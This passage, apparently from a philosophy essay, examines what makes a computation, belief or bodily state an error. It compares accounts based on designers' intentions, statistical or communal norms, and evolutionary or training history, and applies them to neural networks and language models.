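Dewhurst objects to calling any of this miscomputation. *Mechanistic miscomputation* (Dewhurst 2014) argued that a programmer's mistake cannot make a mechanism in good physical order miscompute, since a computer that is instructed to add and does so has carried out its instruction. Dewhurst still counted hardware faults as miscomputation then, but he gave this up in the later paper. Suppose a physical change makes an AND gate behave as an OR gate. On his view, the change may well be a malfunction, but the gate now computes OR correctly. A damaged multiplier that adds is also computing a sum without error. A computer that catches fire has stopped computing, so it isn't computing wrongly either. Dewhurst concludes that there are hardware faults and people's mistakes, but that miscomputation is not a further kind of error.

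Tucker thinks machines can miscompute, but complains that other philosophers have not said what a broken machine computes. A machine whose battery has failed computes nothing. Neither does one whose output is stuck at one voltage whatever the input, since the inputs no longer explain the output. In other cases, Tucker says, we should look only at the machine's own structure to find out what it computes, and outside it, for example at a designer's intentions, to find out what it ought to compute. A machine miscomputes when the two differ. By this account, the faulty program computes pancake pieces when it should compute factorials, whether the cause is a typing slip or a damaged circuit.

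Tucker's account also explains how a machine can give the right output while malfunctioning. He describes a circuit that should treat anything up to 3 volts as a 0 and anything over 5 volts as a 1, and should output 0 for a pair of 1s. A damaged circuit of the same type treats everything up to 6 volts alike. When both inputs receive 6 volts, it outputs 3 volts. By the designer's reading, it has correctly output 0 for a pair of 1s. But because the damaged circuit treats 6 volts the same as 3, Tucker describes it as having output 0 for a pair of 0s. Similarly, the faulty factorial program correctly returns 1 for the input 0.

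Dewhurst and Tucker seem to disagree mostly about a word. Dewhurst is willing to say that a mismatch between what a machine does and what it should do explains what we usually call miscomputation, and he suspects that Tucker might accept his way of putting it. For both, examining the machine shows what it does but not what it should do. Bringing in meaning, as some theories of computation do, does not locate the standard in the machine either. In *(Mis)computation in Computational Psychiatry*, Colombo sets out a definition on which what a system does and what it ought to do both depend on what its states represent. On that definition, 16 is wrong if the program's output stands for a factorial but right if it stands for a number of pancake pieces. But people decide what the output of a program like this one stands for.

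### When nobody wrote the mechanism

The factorial program has a specification, an algorithm and lines of code to consult, but nobody writes down what each part of a neural network is for. The philosopher Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no functions that derive from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The worker who solders a wire into the box believes that it will carry the one, but nobody has such a belief about a particular unit among the millions in a network. If Hurshman is right, a network may fail its owners by labelling a fox as a cat even though no part of it has failed to do what it was for.

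*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 paper, rejects Hurshman's argument. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meanings.) The paper proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do something "if agents design, deploy, or use it" to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next piece of text. A component gets its function from what it contributes to the system. If a component helps the chatbot answer questions by carrying information about grapefruit, carrying that information is its function, even if nobody knows the component exists.

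The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater, partly because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates and could not have imagined them, but they wanted concrete that would stand up to the sea. Since the plates help it do so, forming them was, on the paper's account, the minerals' function. This seems a good answer to Hurshman. Similarly, people knew what bread was for, and that yeast made it rise, long before they knew that yeast was alive.

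The account has more trouble with components that malfunction. By its definition, a component has a function if it contributes to what the system is for, so a component that contributes nothing has no function and cannot fail in it. The paper says that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, which presumably means the contribution it usually makes, or the one its counterpart makes in other copies of the system. If so, the standard for a component depends partly on what is usual, even though people's purposes set the standard for the whole network.

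A network can also make an error when every part performs its function. Suppose a network tells cats from foxes partly with a component that responds to carpet, because most of the cats in its training photographs were indoors. The component contributes by detecting carpet, so that is its deployment function. The network then labels a photograph of a tame fox on a rug "cat". The component has correctly detected carpet, but the network as a whole has made an error, because people wanted it to tell cats from foxes.

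The definition also allows any agent, and two agents may have opposite ends. Suppose a network scores messages for abuse. A forum uses it to delete abusive messages, and a troll uses it to find the most hurtful of his drafts. Both need the network to detect abuse, so a component that helps with this has the same function for both. But another troll wants insults that the forum will let through. He enters one and gets a low score. Relative to the forum's end, this score is an error because the network has missed an insult, but it is correct relative to the troll's end because it accurately predicts what the forum's network will do.

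If the forum and the troll run separate copies, one could give each copy its own function, as with one coin machine in Ohio and another in Panama. If they both send their messages to the same copy over the internet, the same score is both right and wrong. Tucker allows for this in a footnote, saying that a device may miscompute by one person's intentions but not by another's. Dewhurst similarly remarks that computer viruses cause a malfunction by the host machine's standard but work perfectly by their designers' standard.

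That is easy to accept about malfunctions, but harder about what a component represents. The same component would represent abuse, that the forum is about to delete something, and something else for every other use people found for it. One could count only authorised uses, but then somebody has to decide whose authority counts. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that the objectives of training, deployment and the institution in charge may all differ, and that the users may want something else.

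Suppose the forum closes but the network keeps scoring messages from an old archive. Nobody reads the scores, and it gives an insult a low one. This is presumably still an error, because the definition mentions design as well as use, and a calculator in a drawer is still for adding. Dennett's verdict on the device that reached Panama by mistake suggests the opposite. A network that researchers trained only to see what it would learn, and then left on a disk, is a worse case for the account because they did not design it to do anything in particular. Its components would represent nothing until somebody found a use for the network, and then they would all begin to represent things even though none of its weights had changed.

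One might look for a purpose that doesn't depend on the designer alone. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests either whatever corresponds to survival for an AI system or the goal of people and the AI taken together, but does not choose between them. A network stored on a disk doesn't obviously have either. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* could reply that researchers who examine the insides of networks mostly want to explain how well they perform the tasks people currently use them for. That is a fair reason to judge a component by its use when asking whether it has failed to do what we use it for. It doesn't explain why the network gave the insult a low score, because the weights and the message determine that, no matter who owns the network or whether anyone is using it.

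### What the view leaves unexplained about people

On every version of the view, the standard belongs to the people who make or use the machine, not to the machine itself. Philosophers say that artefacts have "derived intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. Dennett's example is an encyclopedia. If someone puts its whole text into a computer that answers typed questions, naive users may think they are communicating with a person, but the computer is still a tool, and its answers have meaning only because of how we use it. When Dennett brought up the coin machine in a discussion of misrepresentation, the philosopher Jerry Fodor immediately called it irrelevant for this reason. The discussion was about how anything could misrepresent the world in the first place, and a machine whose mistakes count as mistakes only because of its owners doesn't help explain that.

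People cannot get their standard in the same way, because nobody designed them. Even if parents have a child to take over the farm, the child does not malfunction by choosing another career. An employer can hire a clerk to add, and then answering 115 for 68 + 57 is wrong by the employer's standard. But someone adding numbers for fun can make the same mistake, and then the only purpose is their own. Kripke's sceptic asked what makes that purpose adding rather than quadding. The view relies on people's purposes to explain why the calculator's answer of 5 is wrong, so its account of the calculator is incomplete until someone answers the sceptic.

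Dennett would treat people the same way as the coin machine. He imagines that Jones, who grew up with horses, arrives on a planet that instead has schmorses, animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, he either wrongly believes that it is a horse or rightly believes that it is a schmorse. Fodor, John Searle and others think there is a fact about what Jones really believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact here than there was about the first balboa, and that the problem of error troubles only people who expect such a fact. If Dennett is right, whether a person has made an error also depends on how it is best to interpret that person, and no special starting point is necessary. If Fodor is right, people have a standard of their own, which cannot have come from a maker or a user.

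## The view that error is departure from what is usual or agreed

Nobody designed people, but perhaps other people set the standard for each person, as a maker does for a calculator. On this view, a person makes a mistake by departing from what is usual in a population, or from what its members agree on. Someone who always answers 115 for 68 + 57 would be wrong because other people answer 125, even though 115 is that person's usual answer.

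### From star positions to the average man

An astronomer who measures a star's position on several nights gets slightly different numbers. According to *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), Greek astronomers kept only the observations that suited their theories, while others trusted the reading they had taken in the best weather. Late in the sixteenth century, some began to average all the readings. Around 1800, Adrien-Marie Legendre gave a more general rule, least squares, which is to choose the value that minimizes the sum of its squared differences from the readings.

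For a single quantity, the average is the value that minimizes the sum of squared gaps from the readings. Suppose five readings of an angle are 12.1, 11.8, 12.3, 11.9 and 11.9 seconds of arc. Their average is 12.0, and the squared gaps from it add up to 0.16. The squared gaps from 11.9, the most frequent reading, add up to 0.21.

Carl Friedrich Gauss assumed that the average is the most probable value and worked out how errors must be distributed for this to be true. The answer was the bell-shaped curve that statisticians now call normal. Campolo notes that the derivation was circular, but Pierre-Simon Laplace soon gave the curve a better foundation, using his proof that many small independent disturbances tend to produce it when they add up.

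Averaging works for stars because each reading is the star's one true position plus an error. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they largely cancel. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of a hundred is about ten times as accurate as a single reading. But if the telescope's scale is off by two arcseconds, all the readings cluster around a wrong value, and the most unusual of them may be the closest to the truth. So even in astronomy, error meant distance from the true position, not from the usual reading, and the average was only evidence of where the true position was.

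The curve's success led people to make larger claims for it. The mathematician Joseph Fourier wrote in 1819 that it was "a preexistent element of universal order". Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer who turned to social science, noticed that crimes and bodily measurements followed much the same curve as astronomers' errors. His best-known data were the chest measurements of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers, which he said varied much as they would if someone had clumsily measured a single soldier that many times. That single soldier was Quetelet's "average man". Campolo cites the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who argued that a characteristic people merely had in common thus came to be treated as an ideal, so that individual departures from it looked like errors.

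But each soldier's chest has its own true size, so a narrow chest is not a bad measurement of an average one, and nothing in the population corresponds to the star. We can always calculate an average, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to match it, and sometimes nobody could, as when the average family has 1.6 children. Quetelet would have had a case if nature had been aiming at one type of man and accidents had deflected it. The curve is no evidence of that, because by Laplace's reasoning many small independent causes would produce it whether or not anything was aiming at the middle.

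Later statisticians dropped the idea. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who studied heredity, and others in demography and psychology found distributions of different shapes, and came to see the differences between people as facts to explain rather than failures. According to the historian Theodore Porter, whom Campolo quotes, the century's central achievement in statistics was to reinterpret the curve as "a law of genuine variation rather than of mere error." Cowles and Knobe add in *The Average Isn't Normal* that Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, regarded normal intelligence as something to improve on.

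Campolo contrasts the astronomers, who had readings but not the true value, with a training program, which has its target from the start. An error is not a departure from what is usual in either case.

### Boorse and the disease that everyone has

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse used statistics more narrowly. His reference class is a group of organisms with the same basic design, which for people means those of the same sex and a similar age. He defined the normal function of a part as the contribution it typically makes to a class member's own survival and reproduction. A part is healthy if it is ready to make that contribution with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that reduces its efficiency below that level.

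Boorse's account is much better than calling every departure from the average a fault. An endurance athlete's slow heart is healthy because it pumps at least as well as other people's. Red hair is unusual but impairs no function. A fibrillating heart is diseased because it pumps far less than is typical, although nobody designed it. The reference classes explain why a five-year-old who cannot have children is not ill but a thirty-year-old who cannot may be. Boorse also wanted the account to be free of value judgements, so that a physiologist could apply it to a wolf without judging whether wolves ought to be healthy.

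The choice of reference class needs defending, because fibrillation is typical among people with fibrillating hearts. Boorse excludes that class because it isn't a natural one, but he allows classes based on age, so on his account poor hearing that is typical at ninety is not a disease in a ninety-year-old. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma has asked what statistical reason there is to define classes by age and sex but not by heavy drinking, since heavy drinkers' livers also have a typical efficiency. It seems hard to answer without assuming that heavy drinkers' livers work badly, which is what the classes were supposed to help us decide.

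A disease that everyone has is a bigger problem. If a virus left every human heart pumping at half its former strength, half strength would be typical, and by Boorse's definition everyone's heart would be healthy. Most people would say that everyone was ill. Boorse saw the difficulty, since nearly everyone has some tooth decay, and added that limitations caused by the environment also count as diseases. That covers the virus and the teeth, but the addition isn't statistical. A defender can also measure what is typical over a long stretch of the species' history, so that hearts after the virus fall short of those of earlier generations. But if the virus stayed long enough, half strength would become typical of the longer period too, and people's hearts would count as healthy without having changed.

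Some real cases favour Boorse. Humans cannot make vitamin C, because the gene that lets most mammals make it is defective in all of us, and hardly anyone calls this a disease. But the reason may be that the defect is harmless, since we get enough of the vitamin from food, rather than that everyone has it. If half of humanity could make vitamin C, the other half would still not be ill as long as they got enough from food.

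### What people mean by "normal"

Statistical accounts may owe some of their appeal to the word "normal". Cowles and Knobe mention the patient who asks, "Doc, is this normal?" The patient is asking for more than a statistic, since a yes is meant as a comfort.

Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), tested how far people mix the average and the ideal when they judge what is normal. They gave 92 people, recruited online, a list of 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third estimated the average amounts, another third gave the ideal amounts, and the rest gave the normal amounts. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities.

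The ideal influenced judgments of what is normal much more for some quantities than for others. People put the average number of lies told in a week at about 24 and the ideal at about 3, and said that about 8 was normal. They put the average percentage of middle-school students who are bullied at 27.6 and the ideal at 2.3, but said that 27.3 was normal. Both items are among the 14 for which the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. For six others, it lay outside that range. For example, people thought the average doctor was 17.8 minutes late and the normal doctor 18.5.

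Another of Bear and Knobe's experiments is better evidence of cause and effect, because they controlled both the average and the ideal. They invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars for a second each. Every picture came with a grade from A to F for how good that stagnar was for hunting, and the computer chose the best length at random for each person. Some participants then moved a slider to make a normal stagnar. The lengths they chose depended on both the average length and the best length. Other participants had to make an average stagnar, and for them the best length had a small effect in the opposite direction. This suggests that the first group's choices weren't just the result of the grades distorting their memory of the average.

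People who call four hours of television abnormal may therefore have already judged that it is too much. This weakens the argument for the statistical view that relies on "abnormal" usually sounding like a criticism. If disapproval is already part of what people mean by the word, its critical tone gives no reason to think that rarity makes something wrong.

People also treat what is common as if it were required. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a study in which children between 4 and 13 learned that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed".

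Language models show something like the first pattern. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) compared the values a model gave when asked for a category's average, its ideal and a sample from it. The sample often lay on the ideal side of the average. So a model's samples are not always a fair guide even to what the same model gives as usual.

### Agreement with the community

Kripke ends his book by appealing to other people, but without relying on averages. In his "sceptical solution", he grants the sceptic that no fact about a speaker makes it true that they mean addition and not quaddition. He asks instead when the rest of us may say that they mean addition. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he answers that the speaker's responses must agree with the community's in enough cases, especially the simple ones. Their wrong answers must not often be bizarre,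 as 5 would be for 68 + 57, but should look like slips in the procedure we use.

The encyclopedia's example of a speaker in error is Smith, who drops every carry, like the box, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. Her own dispositions cannot make that a mistake, but the communal view lets us say that she is wrong, because everyone else says 38. It also explains why we bother to say such things. Someone who wants five apples needs to know which grocers use numbers as other people do. (The box would probably fail Kripke's test. It gets 45 of the 100 single-digit sums wrong, and we would not say that a child with that record had learned to add.)

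Boghossian objected in his 1989 essay that communities are disposed to make mistakes too. Suppose a certain cow looks like a horse from a distance on a dark night. Whatever fools one person will fool others with similar eyes, so nearly everyone would call it a horse. If the community's dispositions determined what "horse" applies to, the word would apply to horses and also to cows like this one on dark nights, and nobody would have made a mistake. Consulting more people removes individual slips but not errors that everyone shares, just as averaging more readings in astronomy removes random errors but not a fault in the telescope's scale. Nor does it help with numbers so large that everyone in the community would die before reaching the last digit.

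Kripke can answer this objection because he had already rejected the theory that the right answer is by definition the one nearly everyone would give. He explains when we may call someone an adder or call an answer a mistake, but leaves open what makes the answer a mistake. He avoids the objection only by giving up on explaining where a standard of correctness comes from.

The solution may also be unstable. The encyclopedia describes an objection from Boghossian, Hattiangadi and others that the sceptic's challenge applies to the solution too. If there is a right and a wrong time to say "Jones means addition", then a rule governs saying it, and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule rather than a variant of it. Perhaps by "agree" we have always meant "quagree", which means agreeing until the end of this year and disagreeing afterwards. If no fact about us settles which we meant, it is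 unclear what we are doing when we check Jones's answers against our own.

The best reply for someone who wants agreement to set the standard is to count the answers people would give after correcting each other, rather than their first answers. If somebody walks up to the animal with a torch and sees a cow, the others take back "horse". This gives the right result and fits how people use one another as a check. But the theory then has to distinguish corrections from other changes of mind, since enough brandy might also lead everyone to agree on a new answer. We trust the answer given by torchlight over the one given after brandy because the torch helps people see what kind of animal it is. That seems to assume that something other than their agreement makes it a cow.

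### Where agreement makes an answer right

In some subjects this assumption is unnecessary. English speakers used to say "a napron". Some misheard it as "an apron" and were at first wrong, but their version became correct as it spread, without anyone discovering anything new about aprons. The same goes for spelling and table manners, where a community's own practice is the only thing it can be wrong about.

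Even here, what most people do does not determine what is correct. Many people write "accommodate" with one m, and they would still be misspelling it if they became the majority, as long as they accepted correction from a dictionary. A speed limit remains the limit on a road where most drivers exceed it. In both cases the standard is what people accept as binding, so error is departure from what is agreed rather than from what is usual.

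Arithmetic is different, though usage does determine what "27 + 35" means. If a whole town used the plus sign for digit-by-digit addition without carrying, 52 would be the right answer there. But suppose the people of another town all forget to carry when they are trying to keep track of their sheep. A farmer who puts 27 sheep in a field with 35 others and writes down 52 will have ten more sheep than he recorded, even if all his neighbours got the same total. People can change the question by using the signs differently, but that doesn't change the answer to the original question. This doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, who could still ask whether the farmer counts his sheep or quounts them. It does show that when people talk about mistakes in arithmetic, they allow for everyone making the same one.

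Experts can share a mistake for decades, as a recent case in mathematics shows. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Performing one after another gives a result that is also in the collection, and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Mathematicians have to take much of such a long proof on trust, and Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat the role of trust and consensus as part of the proof's history.

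In October 2026, Axiom Math released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43 million lines. The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification depends on. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) reports that the project found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof relied. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized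 in Lean*, but experts had accepted a faulty argument for it.

A counterexample here is a particular group for which the assertion is false. The assertion was already false when specialists accepted the 1986 proof, and it would still be false if nobody had noticed in 2026. A defender of the communal view could answer that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and that the 1986 argument always failed by that standard. This is probably the defender's strongest position, but it concedes most of the point. Mathematicians may choose the rules of proof by agreement, but they can still all be wrong about whether a given argument follows them.

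Mathematicians seem to take for granted that accepted work can be wrong. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that they are used to finding mistakes in published work, including theorems that are false as stated, and that they rarely correct them in public. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Confirming them meant going through the mathematics again, because a journal's acceptance of a paper could not settle whether it was correct.

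## The view that evolution and learning supply the standard

Many philosophers of biology look to evolutionary history to explain why a fibrillating heart has gone wrong. Appealing to a maker or a community doesn't work, because nobody designed the heart, and it would be no more use to its owner if everyone else's were fibrillating too. A heart pumps blood, but it also makes a thumping noise and adds about 300 grams to the body's weight. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so only the pumping explains why hearts still exist. On this view, pumping is what hearts are for, and the noise is a side effect.

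The selected function of a part or state is the effect that explains why evolution or learning kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes the philosopher Karen Neander's definition for the parts of organisms. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors or their relatives to reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for the part. Because function depends on the history of the type, a part can have a function it can't currently perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. This function doesn't depend on the damaged gland's dispositions, so it avoids Kripke's objection from error.

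Defenders usually add that they are describing, not prescribing. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, but nothing follows from this about what anyone ought to do. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss defended the same modest idea of correctness for words.

Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers are not for flying, even though its ancestors' forelimbs were. These versions also sensibly imply that our inability to make vitamin C is not a malfunction, since selection presumably stopped weeding out the broken gene once our ancestors were getting plenty from food. But they bring back Boorse's problem with the virus that halves the strength of every heart, because after enough generations the recent history would include only weak hearts, and their weakness would no longer count as a malfunction.

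### Sperm, beavers and three-legged cats

Ruth Millikan, whose *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) did most to establish the theory, pointed out that nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg. A man may release more than a hundred million at a time, and usually none succeeds. Fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are more sperm. So a part's function cannot be defined as what it usually does. The typical sperm is at least ready to fertilise an egg, as Boorse could reply, but he defined a part's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction, and the typical sperm contributes nothing.

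Most of these sperm have nothing wrong with them. A sperm that swims well and arrives second has not done what it is for, but it has not malfunctioned either. Turing drew a similar distinction between a faulty machine and one that works properly but reaches a false conclusion.

Signals can be wrong nearly all the time for the same reason. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. On Millikan's theory, the splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy. Suppose staying put beside a predator does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless dive. Diving is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 1,000, so selection could preserve the habit even if 99 splashes in 100 were false alarms. Those 99 would be errors despite being common, like the fast watch's readings.

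Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot also reach a standard that is neither statistical nor designed, but they do so without using history. In *The Representation of Life* (1995), Thompson examined sentences such as "the cat has four legs". Such a sentence describes how cats live, and a three-legged cat is defective by the standard of that form of life. The sentence doesn't require every cat to have four legs, and it would remain true even if traps had left most cats with three. Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) applies the idea to conduct. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt has something wrong with it. Someone who knew nothing about natural selection, such as Aristotle, could have made these judgements.

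This fits ordinary talk about animals well. It helps less when people disagree about what the form of life is, because Thompson and Foot offer nothing like Neander's definition to settle it. It is also hard to apply to a neural network, which doesn't feed, grow or raise young and may be the only one of its kind, so there is little to say about how its kind lives.

Robert Cummins and Paul Sheldon Davies deny that nature contains malfunctions. In Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole that we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining circulation, but to make a thumping sound if we are explaining how doctors diagnose by listening. A heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation, so it has no function there that it could fail to perform. Davies's *Norms of Nature* (2001) adds an argument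 against selected functions. Selection favoured things that could pump, so if that success defines the type, something that can't pump doesn't belong to the type and can't be a defective member of it.

The usual answer to Davies, which seems right, is that a heart belongs to its type by descent. It grew from copies of the genes that built earlier hearts, and it keeps that ancestry when it stops beating. Davies could accept this history and still ask why the reason a thing exists should be a standard for it. Natural selection presumably kept our liking for sugar because it led people to ripe fruit, yet someone who loses the liking may be no worse off. The history does at least provide a fact, independent of anyone's wishes, that favours one standard over the others, and there was no such fact for the box that drops every carry.

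### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Unlike hearts, beliefs are about things, so to explain false beliefs the theory has to show how a history can give a state its meaning. The simplest causal theory is that a state means whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. On this theory, her state means "cat or small fox", so she is right. The same holds for every apparent error, because whatever causes it becomes part of the state's meaning.

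Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in descriptions such as "horse or cow on a dark night". His best-known case is like Boghossian's cow on a dark night. A certain mental state usually occurs when there is a horse, but a cow on a dark night also causes it, so its causes fit "horse or cow on a dark night" as well as they fit "horse". This is Kripke's objection from error applied to thoughts instead of sums.

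Knowing more about how a network responds doesn't settle what its states stand for. Some researchers check whether large networks treat the same pictures as similar to each other, and take growing agreement as a sign that the networks are converging on reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such comparisons cannot show why a state stands for one thing rather than another. Two networks might agree perfectly because both respond the same way to dogs and to badly lit horses.

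Fred Dretske proposed in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a state gets its meaning during a learning period. A child learning to recognise horses says "horse" to various animals while an adult approves or corrects. By the end of this training, a state in the child's mind occurs only when there is a horse, and that fixes its meaning. If a cow on a dark night later sets off the state, this is an error because the state already means "horse".

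Fodor made two objections. First, nothing marks the moment when a child stops learning, so there is no principled point at which responding to a cow stops contributing to the state's meaning and becomes a mistake. Second, even if there were such a point, a cow seen on a dark night during the lessons would also have set off the state, and it was only luck that none appeared. The lessons therefore connected the state with horses or cows on dark nights.

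Training an artificial network often has a definite end, and a log may record exactly when the weights last changed. For a network that nobody trains again, this almost completely answers Fodor's first objection. But many networks go through several stages of training, each with its own end. A language model may finish learning to predict text in March, finish training on ratings in June and get an update in September. If the June training can change what the model's states mean, defenders of this view have to explain why the meanings were provisional in March but not in June.

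Fodor's second objection still holds. Suppose the training set has 5,000 photographs of horses, 5,000 of other animals and none of cows at night. A network that had learned "horse" and one that had learned "horse or cow on a dark night" would have the same loss on all 10,000, because the two rules agree on every photograph. Which rule a network actually learns is a question for experiment. One could answer that training would have corrected the second network if the set had included a cow at night, but this depends on the labeller typing "cow". If the photograph had fooled the labeller too, the label would have been "horse", and training would have reinforced the confusion.

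Networks also reveal a difficulty that is easier to miss in children. Dretske required the state to occur only with horses by the end of learning. Training rarely brings a large network's loss down to zero, so the network still classifies some cows as horses when training ends. The state's meaning therefore can't come from a perfect match with horses in training. A better candidate is whatever the training was correcting the network towards, which depends on selection rather than correlation.

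### A magnet and a frog

By 1986 Dretske had taken up that question himself. He suggested that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and looked for a simple case of error, which he called "nature's way of making a mistake". Some marine bacteria can't tolerate much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into the mud, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die.

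This looks like an error about where the oxygen is. But one can also say that the tiny magnets are there to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they indicated it correctly and the bar magnet did the harm. The bacteria found the mud by following the field, so selection for finding the mud was also selection for following the field. Dretske concluded that the case was not a clear error. He came to require that a creature be able to learn new signs of the same distant thing, because then no fixed list of nearby signs would fit its history equally well. This requirement excludes whatever creatures can perceive from birth, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general one.

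Millikan determines what a signal means by looking at the mechanism that uses it. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, its visual system sends a signal that makes its tongue shoot out. In the past, the mechanism that moves the tongue did its job of feeding frogs only when there was food at the spot. The signal therefore means that there is food there, not that there is light or a certain pattern on the retina, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake.

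Millikan's method can give strange results when the benefit of an inner state has little to do with what the creature notices. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind animals in which a mutation produces an inner state in response to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it gets the kimu out of their way. By her method, the state means that no snorfs are about, but Pietroski thought it plainly means that something red is there.

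### What training a language model selects for

A language model's position is somewhat like that of the bacteria. It receives text rather than the world beyond it, much as the bacteria detect the magnetic field rather than the mud. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the model's internal states can still be about the world, regardless of how readers interpret its output. They require that a state carry information about something in the world, and that training kept the state because it carries that information.

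The first condition is easier to meet. People write text after dealing with the world, so text carries information about it. Most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise treats links to the world through other people's words as ordinary, but doubts that models have functions directed at particular things in the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) goes further, arguing that on the leading theories of representation a model's activations, the numbers passing through it, can be true or false. Part of its evidence is that researchers can read facts about the world off those numbers. Fodor's point applies here too, because the same numbers also carry information about words, so this evidence is not enough by itself.

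The dispute is over the second condition. The base model's training compares each prediction only with the next word. Companies then commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict their preferences, and adjust the model towards answers that the second network predicts people will rate highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if the raters reward factual accuracy, a state that helps to produce true answers survives because of how the world is, and so has the function of tracking the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that the states of a base model represent which words occur together, and that the later training redirects them towards what people believe.

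Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a false sentence to test these readings on. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that hasn't been retrained will still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

Suppose that 90 per cent of the people who write that sentence still put "Warsaw" and 10 per cent put "Kraków", and that a base model assigns those same probabilities. Its average loss on the sentence is about 0.33. If the model had the news and swapped the two probabilities, its average loss would rise to about 2.08, and further training would push it back to the false answer. Williams concludes that, for a base model, "Warsaw" is still a success. On the word-statistics reading, the state behind the answer is also correct, since "Warsaw"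 does usually come next.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training on text alone sometimes selects for states about the world. A fact can be mentioned in many ways, so tracking the fact can be a more efficient way to predict text than storing all the sentences. Their best example is a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that match the board position. When researchers altered those states to flip a piece from one player to the other, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. If a base model has a state that tracks capital cities in this way, the model is wrong about Poland even when it predicts the text perfectly.

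The Othello result is impressive, but it doesn't distinguish the board from the record of it. If the transcripts had regularly misprinted one square, the network would have lowered its loss by tracking the misprint. Coelho Mollo and Millière could fairly reply that a function depends on what actually happened, and that there were no misprints. But then the board and the record agreed throughout training, as the mud and the magnetic field did for the bacteria, so the history gives no reason to choose one over the other.

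There is at least a possible test for capital cities. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which adding a particular set of numbers partway through a model's calculation turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The same numbers turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though they had no effect for 37 per cent of countries. The model therefore uses some relation between countries and cities, but that relation might be that the city is the country's capital or that the two names appear in the same sentences. Williams proposes using cases where these relations differ, as they probably do for Australia, which people often mention along with Sydney. Researchers would push the model's internal states closer to the pattern for one relation and then to the pattern for the other. The push that improved the predictions more would indicate which relation the model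 relies on.

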